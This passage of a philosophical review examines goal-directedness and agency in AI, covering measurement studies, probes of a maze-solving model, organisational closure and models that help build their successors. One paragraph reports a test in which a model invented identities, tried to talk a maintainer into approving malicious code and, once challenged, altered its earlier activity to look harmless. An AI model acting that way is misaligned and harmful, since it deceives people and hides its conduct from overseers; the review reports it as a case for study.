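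GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same capabilities − random performance).

Suppose a model would build towers averaging 15 centimetres if it chose at random and 17 if it made full use of its skills, and its actual towers average 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with weak skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

It is hard to find out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues used simulated block tasks that they could break into smaller tasks and test separately. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how well it would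 choose blocks in the larger task if it measured just as carefully.

In another task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these, including the measuring. The researchers gave each of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 attempts at each task with three, four and five blocks.

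Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

The score differed from a simple measure of performance. No model built the towers perfectly in the third task, yet those two models scored very highly on it because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was all they had to do, but did no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait.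 Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

The evidence is limited to tasks involving blocks and to models from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The method assumes that a model knows how to combine the smaller tasks, since otherwise bad planning would look like a lack of effort. It measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model that took one measurement because training had rewarded brevity would get a low score while successfully pursuing a different target.

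### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense corridors.

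The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of attempts. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games. If so, a target left over from training was competing with the one in the instructions.

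Probes are small separate networks trained to read information from a larger network's activity. From the model's activity just before it began to reason, a probe could reconstruct about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares on the map. It often blurred the positions of the agent and the goal, but its best guess for each was less than two squares away on average, even in the largest mazes.

This made it possible to check whether the model's mistaken moves made sense given its own picture of the maze. About 58 per cent of them were correct on the reconstructed map. That is suggestive, but some of these matches may be coincidences. When the goal lies diagonally from the agent on an open floor, two of the four possible moves are correct, so many mistakes would count as correct even on a badly wrong map. The model's moves also generally fitted the true map slightly better than the reconstructed one.

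After the reasoning, the probes recovered the map less accurately (60 per cent, down from 75) but predicted the next move more accurately (66.5 per cent, up from 41.5). Guessing would give 25 per cent. Plans of five or more moves were easier to read before the reasoning.

None of this shows that the model has an internal state that makes the goal square its goal. A model told to avoid the square would also need to represent where it is. The researchers also did not establish that the information they found guides the model's moves. Altering the model's activity at a single layer did not change its choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the map itself or just before the model's answer.

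### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better experiments would settle the matter. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to MEG than they suggest. They argue that if there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from a mouse pursuing cheese. MEG gives both a score of zero. They reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. But a score of zero means the behaviour gives no evidence of being directed at the cheese, which seems right when nothing the mouse does could get it any.

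Their argument about detail is much stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger. An observer could distinguish some of these goals by changing the food, but could then ask whether the mouse wants it now or would accept it later, and such questions have no obvious end. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and many matches would fit either goal.

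They also point out that MEG treats the mouse as the only agent in its world. If two mice in the grid are watching each other, the best move for each depends on what the other is likely to do. Game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They think measures based on a system's internals face the same difficulties. Different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. A mouse may also reliably find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese the goal lies in the mouse's surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network's activity on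 a particular input may be readable when its raw weights are not, as the maze probes show.

One can accept most of this without concluding that goals are subjective. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, since a passenger may be still relative to a train and moving relative to the track, but it is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the variables and the utility function, the mouse's score depends on what the mouse does. The comparison is imperfect, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track, but nobody has a rule for converting directedness towards cheese into directedness towards protein. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject the measures as fundamentally misguided, but they want researchers to be open about the assumptions behind them and to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in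 realistic simulations with several agents.

### When goal explanations are useful

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) separate two questions that are conflated in this dispute: whether a system is a candidate for having goals, and whether explaining something in terms of a goal is helpful.

Bourrat and Barron use a thought experiment to decide what counts as a candidate. Something is a candidate if it could be moved elsewhere in its normal environment and still keep itself going and reproduce for a while. Most whole organisms pass, and so does a honeybee colony, since beekeepers often move hives. A heart fails because a surgeon would have to connect it to the right vessels. A human gene fails because the cell will copy it only if it sits in a suitable place in the DNA. Some stretches of DNA called retrotransposons pass because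 they carry instructions for the proteins that copy them to new places. Bourrat and Barron admit that the result depends on which environment one counts as normal.

Explanations in terms of goals can be useful even for things that fail the test. A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book with fluid dynamics, muscle chemistry and nerve signals, while "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough. Such shorthand also suggests hypotheses, but it can mislead by hiding detail. Biologists once thought a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her.

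On this view, whether to explain something by its goals is a practical matter, but whether it is a candidate for having goals is not, so the two approaches could coexist. An observer may find it useful to credit a gene with the aim of copying itself while holding that only self-sustaining systems are candidates for goals. However, Bourrat and Barron's test is much looser than closure, because it requires only that something can keep going, not that its parts maintain one another. They also think that anything a goal explains could in principle be explained mechanically, and they decline to say which candidates really have goals.

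### Five points of comparison

The table shows how the two approaches differ. The organisational column describes only intrinsic goals, because organisational theorists accept that people can give a machine extrinsic ones.

| | Optimisation target | Organisational account |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the goal? | A designer, a user, training, or an observer looking for the best prediction | What the system needs in order to go on existing |
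| Where does it reside? | In a setting, a program or trained weights, or in the fit between a model and the system | In the mutual dependence of the system's constraints |
| What counts as failure? | Falling short of the target | Failing to maintain the conditions of existence or, on Bich's revised account, maintaining them less well than possible |
| What does failure do to the system? | Nothing, unless the target happens to affect its survival | It weakens the system and can destroy it |
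| Can the goal change while the system stays the same? | Usually | No, though the activities that serve it can |

The thermostat is the easiest case. The householder sets its goal by turning the dial, and the dial's position encodes that goal. If the room doesn't reach the set temperature, the thermostat has failed but isn't harmed. Turning the dial to 15 degrees changes the goal but doesn't otherwise change the thermostat. An organisational theorist accepts all of this and adds only that the goal is extrinsic.

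The two approaches give different answers for the bacterium. An observer might choose a high concentration of sugar as the bacterium's target because this predicts when it will change direction. That target is in the observer's model, or perhaps in the proteins that link the bacterium's sensors to its swimming. A run of bad turns counts as failure, even if the bacterium has plenty of food. An organisational theorist would say that the bacterium's own organisation fixes the goal, and that sugar matters because the cell uses it to maintain its membrane and enzymes. Bad turns then count as failure only if they impair this maintenance, and the bacterium dies if they continue for long enough.

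The difference is clearest when we try to change the goal. If a biologist alters a signalling protein so that the bacterium swims away from sugar, its optimisation target changes, but the bacterium stays much the same and survives in a rich broth. On the organisational account, its intrinsic goal has not changed, because it is still maintaining itself, only with a worse way of finding food. To remove that goal, the biologist would have to stop the bacterium from maintaining itself, which would soon destroy it. This follows because the theory identifies an organism's goal with its existence, so it is not independent evidence for the theory.

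A robot vacuum cleans a flat and returns to its charging dock when its battery runs low. The manufacturer set both targets, a clean floor and a charged battery, in the robot's software. If the robot leaves dust behind, nothing happens to it. If it fails to reach the dock, it stops, which looks more like a bacterium starving. But its motor, wheels and circuits stay intact, and if someone puts it on the dock a month later, it will work as well as before, apart from some wear on the battery.

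The owner could install software that made the robot patrol the flat instead of cleaning it. They could also delete the docking routine and carry the robot to its dock by hand. It would still be the same robot, so on the organisational account neither cleaning nor docking is an intrinsic target.

The robot would do better on Bourrat and Barron's test, although they confine the test to biology. It can return to its dock from almost anywhere in the flat, whereas a thermostat has to be in the right place to control the heating. But the robot does not replace its worn brushes or build other robots, so it would pass only for a limited time, and only if the test does not require reproduction.

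### Self-maintenance as a target

Someone who favours the optimisation view could reply that self-maintenance is just one more target. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, including such things as its temperature and energy supply, and let V be the set of states in which it is viable, meaning that it can go on living. Give the system 1 point for each hour it spends in V and 0 for each hour outside it. Over T hours, its utility is

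U = Σ 1[x(t) ∈ V], summed from t = 1 to T,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the system is viable at that time and 0 if it is not. The expected utility is the sum of the probabilities that it is viable at each hour. If leaving V means death, this is simply its expected lifetime up to T.

A system that maximises this formula will act before it reaches the edge of V, as Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity requires, and will avoid wasting material that it may need later. The formula therefore explains why *E. coli* has reason to prepare to digest lactose while some glucose remains, why responding to the synthetic chemical IPTG is a mistake, and why sugar is worth pursuing at all.

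The organisational account leaves open the period over which to judge what is better for an organism. Suppose a bacterium can stay where it is, live for 10 hours and then starve, or it can leave for a richer patch, with a 20 per cent chance of dying at once and an 80 per cent chance of living for 100 hours. Over 10 hours, staying gives an expected 10 viable hours and leaving gives 8. Over 100 hours, staying still gives 10 and leaving gives 80. Which option is better for the bacterium depends on the period chosen, and the mutual dependence of its constraints does not determine that period. Bourrat and Barron make a related point about a cheetah, whose goal may be to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on the timescale.

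### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not specify whose survival is at stake. A laboratory incubator that keeps a bacterial culture at 37 degrees behaves as if it were maximising the time the bacteria spend in V, though its own survival is not involved.

One could require that x(t) describe the system that does the controlling. That excludes the incubator but not the robot, if the robot's viable states are those in which its battery has some charge. Mossio and Bich's complaint about set points applies again, because the manufacturer chose the limits of V for the robot, while a cell's limits follow from what its parts need to maintain one another. To exclude the robot as well, one could require that V contain only states in which the system's activity maintains the parts that carry it out, but that is very nearly closure of constraints. The reduction therefore seems to work only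 when the choice of V already includes the organisational account.

The formula also treats the controller as given, as do the feedback models that Mossio and Bich criticise. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, nothing a system does can damage its policy. A cell has no separate policy of this kind, because its responses depend on its proteins, and if it fails to replace them it loses the ability to respond. The regulatory control that Bich emphasises also depends on parts the system has to maintain.

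Measuring a system's directedness towards V also gives odd results. In a warm, rich broth, almost anything a bacterium does will leave it viable for the next hour. If every option is equally safe, its MEG score for staying alive is exactly zero, for the same reason that the score fell when the goal beside the cliff grew larger. The score rises only when conditions are harsh enough that the bacterium's behaviour affects whether it survives. But for an organisational theorist, a bacterium in rich broth has the same intrinsic goal as one close to starvation. This is a problem for anyone who thinks MEG measures how much of a goal a system has. It isn't a problem for MacDermott and colleagues, because they regard MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal and accept that a system may have a goal without such evidence.

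### Prediction or explanation?

Whether these omissions affect prediction depends on what the modeller includes in x(t). A simple model of the toy cell that tracks only the nutrients inside it would wrongly predict that the cell recovers when someone washes out the poison after several hours, because it leaves out the decay of the membrane. A similar model of a thermostat would correctly predict recovery, since a thermostat works normally when power returns after several hours.

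The modeller can correct the mistake by adding the condition of the membrane, the enzyme and the channel to x(t), with equations for how each depends on the others. The corrected model predicts that the cell will not recover. It still uses only ordinary mathematics, and its utility function is still the time spent in V. The modeller learned which variables to include from the organisational account. That knowledge improves prediction, particularly over long periods or after damage, when the modeller can no longer assume that a system's parts still work.

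An organisational theorist and a sceptic could use the same complete model of the cell and expect the same result from every experiment, yet still disagree about how to explain its behaviour. The equations show why the cell's limits lie where they do, but not whether staying within them is the cell's own goal or merely what its parts cause it to do.

Behaviour alone may also fail to show whether a system maintains itself as an end or as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will appear at least as directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. If what the cleaning robot does tonight affects tomorrow's floors only through its battery charge, it will appear at least as directed at a full battery as at clean floors. An observer could test whether charging is a means by giving the robot a floor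 it can finish only by running its battery flat. If it finishes the floor, charging was probably a means. If it returns to the dock, the observer still won't know whether the charge is its final target or whether it is saving power for another day's cleaning.

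## Do today's AI systems maintain themselves?

A robot vacuum's behaviour may not show whether it is pursuing a full battery or a clean floor. Under the organisational account, the test is instead whether its activity maintains the constraints it depends on. For a machine, we can check this by finding out where its parts come from and who replaces them.

Montévil and Mossio wrote their definitions for organisms and did not discuss language models. Applying the definitions to the booking agent, its memory files, its successors and the firm that runs it therefore goes beyond what they claimed.

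### The booking agent, constraint by constraint

While the agent looks for flights to Lisbon, current flows through chips in a data centre, transistors switch on and off, and heat passes into the cooling system. The switching of the transistors carries out the computation, so the computation is not a further process alongside these.

The weights are a constraint on that switching. With different weights, the same request would lead to different text, which meets the first condition in the definition. Generating text leaves the weights unchanged, which meets the second. The chips hold the weights as electric charges. Reading a charge drains it, and the chip immediately restores it, much as an enzyme returns to its original state by the end of a reaction.

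The table lists the main constraints, with rough figures for the times.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Pace of the process | How long the constraint lasts | Does the agent's activity make or repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits on the chips | Flow of current | Under a billionth of a second | Years | No. Factories make them and technicians replace them |
| Weights | Computation of the next piece of text | About a hundredth of a second | Until the developer retires the model | No. An earlier training run produced them |
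| Surrounding software | Conversion of text into commands | Seconds | Days or months between updates | Not during the booking. Engineers update it, often with a model's help |
| Cooling system | Removal of heat | Seconds to minutes | Years | No. Technicians maintain it |
| Record of the booking so far | Computation of the next piece of text | About a hundredth of a second | Until the booking ends | Yes |

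One part of an AI agent's hardware does maintain another. The charges that store the weights in memory leak away in a fraction of a second, so a refresh circuit keeps restoring them. But nothing in the agent maintains the refresh circuit, and the circuit would do the same job if the memory held random numbers.

The record is the only constraint that the agent produces. When an airline's site rejects a payment, the rejection goes into the record and changes what the agent does next. But the record doesn't help maintain the weights, software or chips. Earlier parts of the record shape later parts, but the later parts don't repair the earlier ones, so the record lacks the mutual dependence that closure requires.

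At any given moment, a cell also relies on parts that it isn't renewing, so the test has to cover a period long enough for every constraint to wear out. For the agent this means several years, during which chips fail and technicians replace them regardless of how well the agent books flights.

The agent therefore lacks closure, and on the organisational account its goal of booking a flight is extrinsic. Unlike the poisoned toy cell, which nobody could revive after its membrane had gone, the agent can be restored after a power cut. The charges that store its weights disappear within moments, but an operator can reload the weights from a disk a month later.

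### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches the same conclusion about algorithms in general. From this he argues that artificial "agents" are not agents, and that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from the present kind of AI research. He bases his argument on three contrasts between organisms and algorithms.

The first is that organisms manufacture themselves. A cell's primary goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's objective, data and computing environment all come from someone else, so in Jaeger's view it always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. He adds that an algorithm can't spend energy on persisting, because people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works.

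For this last point, the fair comparison is between a cell and a running machine, because an algorithm is an abstract procedure and uses no energy. The machine uses a great deal of energy, but none of it goes into making its chips. It therefore still fails the test, and Jaeger is right about self-manufacture, though for a slightly different reason.

Jaeger's second contrast is that engineers keep hardware and software separate, so that one computer can run any program, whereas in a cell the two can't be separated. DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, but those enzymes only take their working shape in the chemistry of the living cell, which DNA does not encode. He thinks putting software into a robot makes no difference, because people still have to supply the sensors and motors. This contrast helps explain why the booking agent can fail without being damaged. It doesn't rule out a machine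 that keeps hardware and software separate but still controls the manufacture of its own hardware, though nobody has built one.

The third contrast is between what Jaeger calls large and small worlds. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to work out which problems matter before it can solve any. An algorithm's world is small, consisting of its code, its data and the machine it runs on, all already defined. Even a bacterium can tell food from poison because the difference matters to it. For Jaeger, nothing matters to an algorithm, so it doesn't face the problem of relevance.

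He then connects this to general intelligence, which he defines as requiring seven abilities. He thinks people can formalise only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are using common sense, setting one's own goals, handling ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows.

Jaeger's expectation that AI systems would stay confined to the realm of symbols and rely on people to mediate their effects on the world has not held up well. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity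 to make it look harmless. Somebody had given the model its goal, but the problem was not well defined just because it arrived as text, since the model had to find out for itself which people were relevant and what might persuade them.

Jaeger's argument also has a logical gap. Mossio and Bich argued that self-maintenance is enough to give a system a goal, but Jaeger needs the converse, that nothing can have goals of its own without self-maintenance. If this is made true by definition, "AI systems have no intrinsic goals" just means that they don't maintain themselves, and implies nothing further about what they can do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person supplies an end goal and leaves the system to find the plans and sub-goals, because the person can hardly specify every step in advance. A system could be very good at this without having any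 stake in the result.

### The library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, are more careful about what follows. They readily grant that language models count as agents on some theories, such as the view that having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. They judge the models by the enactive tradition's stricter standard, on which an agent must meet three conditions:

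- **Individuality.** It produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Its own conditions of survival determine what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and not merely something that they push about.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model clearly fails the first. They find it hard even to identify the individual, which could be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the hardware, though the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing. This is harder still when one set of weights serves thousands of users at once. Using a model also doesn't change its weights, whereas practising a habit strengthens it.

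The model also fails the second condition, because nothing it does puts it at risk. It had nothing at stake in the formula that scored its output during training. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in how models repeat mistakes and identify them only when someone asks. This symptom is weaker evidence than the absence of risk itself, since developers can train a model to check its work as it goes. The booking agent tries another airline without a reminder, but it loses nothing if every airline turns it down. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise think that measuring, controlling and acting are meaningful only in a materially precarious system.

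Today's AI systems partly meet the third condition. A bare model produces text only when prompted, but each piece of text becomes part of the input for the next, so the model alters the path it is following. Tools, memory and planning give it more ways to do so. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that, without a task, some agents ran projects with version numbers and requirements, some designed experiments on themselves, and others coined phrases such as "conceptual gravity" to describe their own workings. One might not expect a purely reactive system to do any of this. But a language-model agent keeps running only because the surrounding software keeps calling the model, so this activity doesn't make the model the source of the loop.

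Barandiaran and Almendros classify a language model as an "interlocutor automaton" rather than an autonomous agent. An automaton carries out long sequences of operations without supervision but doesn't define its own norms. This one operates in language and mediates between its users and the enormous body of writing it was trained on, so they also call it a library that talks. They distinguish operations, which outsiders define by the end state they lead to, from actions, which have a purpose for whoever performs them. Booking a flight is an action when a traveller does it and an operation when an AI system does it, and they use "task" for what the two have in common.

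They also explain why the operation looks so much like an action. The training text is full of people pursuing purposes, so the model's output is structured like purposeful activity, and later training keeps that output within limits people find sensible. On their view, the purposes belong to the people who wrote the text and trained the model.

Barandiaran and Almendros worry that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics will overlook how much they can change human agency. They coin the term "midtended" for cases in which a person and a model together produce something close to an intention. Unlike a hammer, the model helps shape what its user intends. For example, a writer might begin a sentence, accept the model's ending and come to regard it as what they meant all along.

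### An agent with memory files

Suppose the booking agent keeps two files of notes between sessions, one listing the traveller's preferences and the other describing procedures that have worked. The agent reads both at the start of each session and may revise them at the end. Its activity now produces constraints on what it does in later sessions.

Two recent works would describe this as self-maintenance. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, calls agents that plan, act and evaluate themselves "autopoietic circuits", and uses "operational closure" to mean that a system stays coherent as its circumstances change. *OpenLife* (2026) defines life-like autonomy as acting so as to contribute to one's own continued existence. Both standards are much looser than closure of constraints. An agent can meet the first by following a plan coherently, even if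 it produces nothing that it runs on, and a robot vacuum can meet the second by docking to recharge.

By the stricter standard, ordinary memory files don't create closure. A file stays on the disk whether or not the agent rewrites it, so it doesn't depend on the agent for its upkeep. The weights and chips don't depend on the files either.

A contrived pair of files can, however, meet all three conditions for closure. Suppose the software deletes any file that hasn't been rewritten for a week. The procedures file contains an instruction to rewrite the preferences file after every booking, and the preferences file contains an instruction to rewrite the procedures file. Each file then shapes the process that renews the other, neither changes while doing so, and the pair can't be divided into two closed sets.

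This closure belongs to the files, and the model is part of their environment, as a host cell is for a virus. The intrinsic goal, if there is one, is for the notes to persist, not for the traveller to get a flight. Bich's extra requirement of regulatory control would exclude this case only until someone added a line telling the agent to rebuild a damaged file from past bookings.

Other things do nearly all the work of maintaining the two text files, and defenders of the account will probably object on that ground. But every organism also relies on constraints it doesn't maintain, and the definition doesn't limit how many. The example is the software version of García-Valdecasas's ring of catalysts, and it is much easier to make. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that two text files have a goal has another reason to doubt that closure is sufficient for having one.

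### A model that helps to build its successor

At some AI firms, the loop includes code as well as notes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The figure was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code had written about 90 per cent of its own code. The surrounding software is therefore a constraint that the model's own activity now largely produces, though the model does not produce it while doing a task such as booking a flight.

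The loop through training would run as follows:

1. A model's weights shape the code that it writes.
2. Engineers review the code, and some of it goes into the programs that train the next model.
3. Those programs shape the next model's weights.
4. The next model takes over and writes more code.

No single model maintains itself in this way. The old model's weights were finished before it wrote any of the code, and its work does nothing to preserve them. Maturana and Varela contrasted self-producing machines with "allopoietic" ones, which make something other than themselves. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) illustrates this with a car factory, which produces cars rather than factories. A model that writes training code is allopoietic too, even though the model it helps to make resembles it. Comparing the line of models to a salmon and its eggs would not support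 the case for self-maintenance either, because none of these models has closure.

The case for closure is stronger if "the current model" and "the training code" refer to roles that successive models and versions of the code can fill. Over several generations, the code depends on models to update it, and each model depends on the code. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes closure as a fixed point, meaning that the network of production produces the same functions it started from. Rosen's version concerns functions rather than particular objects, so a successor that does the same job could count as a replacement. Montévil and Mossio's version fits less well because it concerns particular structures. A cell replaces a worn-out enzyme with one of the same kind, whereas developers design a new model to differ from the one it replaces.

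The strength of the loop depends on how much difference the model makes. The 80 per cent figure covers all the code that Anthropic merged, not just training code, and the new weights also depend on data, objectives and hardware. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers still direct and review the work, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

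By that last estimate from Anthropic, the research would take less than twice as long without Claude, whereas a reaction without its enzyme can take centuries. The definition requires only some difference, so the model meets it, but the loop is weak. It also depends on the engineers at every step. The model is a functional part of the company's system for producing models, and any goal that comes from the loop belongs to that system.

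### The model and the firm

In the widest loop, customers pay for a model's output, and the firm spends the revenue on chips, electricity and staff, who keep the model running and build the next one. Here the model's good work does help to replace the chips. If customers stopped paying for it, the firm would eventually switch it off.

The firm's constraints are the things that direct its revenue, including its models, code, data centres, contracts and people, many of which depend on each other. Revenue is more like the food an organism takes in than a constraint, because the firm uses it up. Sales are not the firm's only source of money. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic, which investors valued at almost a trillion dollars, was preparing in June to sell shares to the public.

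The rule about division is the obstacle, because a firm fails it for the same reason the party of hunters and cooks does. Leaving the people out doesn't help, since the other constraints no longer maintain one another without technicians and engineers. A defender who relaxes the rule for beehives can also relax it for firms, or can say that a firm tends toward closure, as some ecologists say of ecosystems.

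The firm persists, and it can replace any one of its models. Willison (2026) gives estimates from the card company Ramp of how its customers divided their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 took 28 per cent, the newer and more expensive Fable 5 took 8 per cent, and the older Opus 4.5 took 0.7 per cent. Withdrawing Opus 4.5 would hardly affect the firm, and might even help it by freeing chips for a model that earns more. On the organisational account, a model that brings in revenue has a function in the firm, as a liver does in a body, but it doesn't follow that the model has the goal of staying in service. Car makers also depend on selling cars, but we don't infer from this that a car has an interest in the company's survival.

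| System | Does it have closure? | Whose closure? | What is the model? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model run as an agent | No | Nobody's | A device with extrinsic goals | Application of the definitions; Jaeger, and Barandiaran and Almendros, argue in print that such models do not produce themselves |
| Agent with ordinary memory files | No | Nobody's | A device with extrinsic goals | Application |
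| Files that must renew each other | Yes, by the letter of the definition | The files' | Part of the files' environment | Application |
| Models that help to train their successors | Weakly, if a successor counts as a replacement | The developer's production system, including its engineers | A functional part | Application |
| Model, firm, customers and revenue | Only under a relaxed rule about division | The firm's | A functional part that the firm can replace | Application |

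### Eight kinds of agency

The firm also appears in Fourie's typology, which concerns what type of agency an AI system might have, not whether it has any. The typology combines three distinctions, between moral and legal agency, individual and collective agency, and human and non-human agents.

| Type | Example or case | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult | Conventional |
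| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or an AI system that can act in law | Controversial |
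| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. It requires more than legal personhood, which even a newborn has, but unlike moral agency it doesn't depend on inner motives. Fourie thinks it could therefore become reasonable to treat an AI system as a legal agent without deciding whether it is a moral one. This would matter most when a system causes harm that nobody can trace to a particular human decision. The system's legal status would add to the responsibility of its developers and owners, not replace it.

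Fourie places the enactive view at the sceptical end of the debate, citing Barandiaran and Almendros, but otherwise makes no use of self-maintenance in the typology. Self-maintenance does bear on the problem of how to hold such an agent to account, which Fourie leaves open. A fine works on a corporation because the corporation can run out of money and cease to exist. If nothing is at stake for a model, a court could still order someone to alter it or switch it off, but that would be more like recalling a faulty product than punishing an offender.

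### Agency without self-production

Several philosophers reject the idea that an agent has to produce itself. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of five properties: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how far it can affect the world directly, how well it can plan for the long term, and whether it can act for reasons. None of these depends on who makes the system's parts. The booking agent would presumably score above a bacterium for planning and well below the traveller for autonomy.

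Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether language models only pass on what other people meant, as a library does, or mean things themselves. Language models sometimes use new names for new things. Suppose a programming agent finds a fault that nobody has noticed and calls it "the Tuesday bug" in its notes. No author in the training text was referring to that fault, so it is hard to see whose meaning the model could be passing on. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and so a limited form of agency. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

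Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the model may have picked up the human practice of naming things and applied it to a new case. They think a model's output gets its meaning only secondhand, from the training text, and thirdhand when the model builds on its own earlier output. But people also learn to name things from others, and nobody concludes that their names refer only secondhand. To resist the comparison, one would have to say that people have something at stake when they speak and models don't, which relies again on the premise in dispute.

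In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act. Like Lederman and Mahowald, they ask how a system works and behaves, not how it stays in existence. An organisational theorist can accept much of what such studies find. A model could represent a flight to Lisbon as its goal and choose its steps accordingly, and the goal would still be extrinsic. To that extent, the two sides use "agent" to mean different things. They disagree only if the organisational theorist adds that a system that doesn't produce itself has no goals of its own in any sense that matters. Neither Jaeger nor Barandiaran and Almendros give an argument for this claim that someone outside their tradition would have to accept.

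A strict threshold for agency need not mention self-production. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) count a system as an agent if it determines what it does next, within limits set by its surroundings, its abilities, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has developed a habit of pushing mugs off tables qualifies. They exclude a single-celled organism, although it regulates itself, because they think its responses depend on its kind and not on its own history. Enactivists reach nearly the opposite conclusion, since they treat the bacterium as a prime example of an agent.

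Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents either. They thought a model might become one if engineers combined an existing design for simulated characters that store and recall their experiences with another for a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. On their account, the booking agent's memory files would matter a great deal because they give it a history that affects what it does, whereas on the organisational account the files change almost nothing.

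Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, in which the training program corrects each output against a right answer, are not. Both learn which outputs to produce for which inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. If this carries over to language models, a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, but it can become one when developers then reward it for completing tasks. The two versions could have the same number of weights and run on the same chips, and neither would maintain itself.

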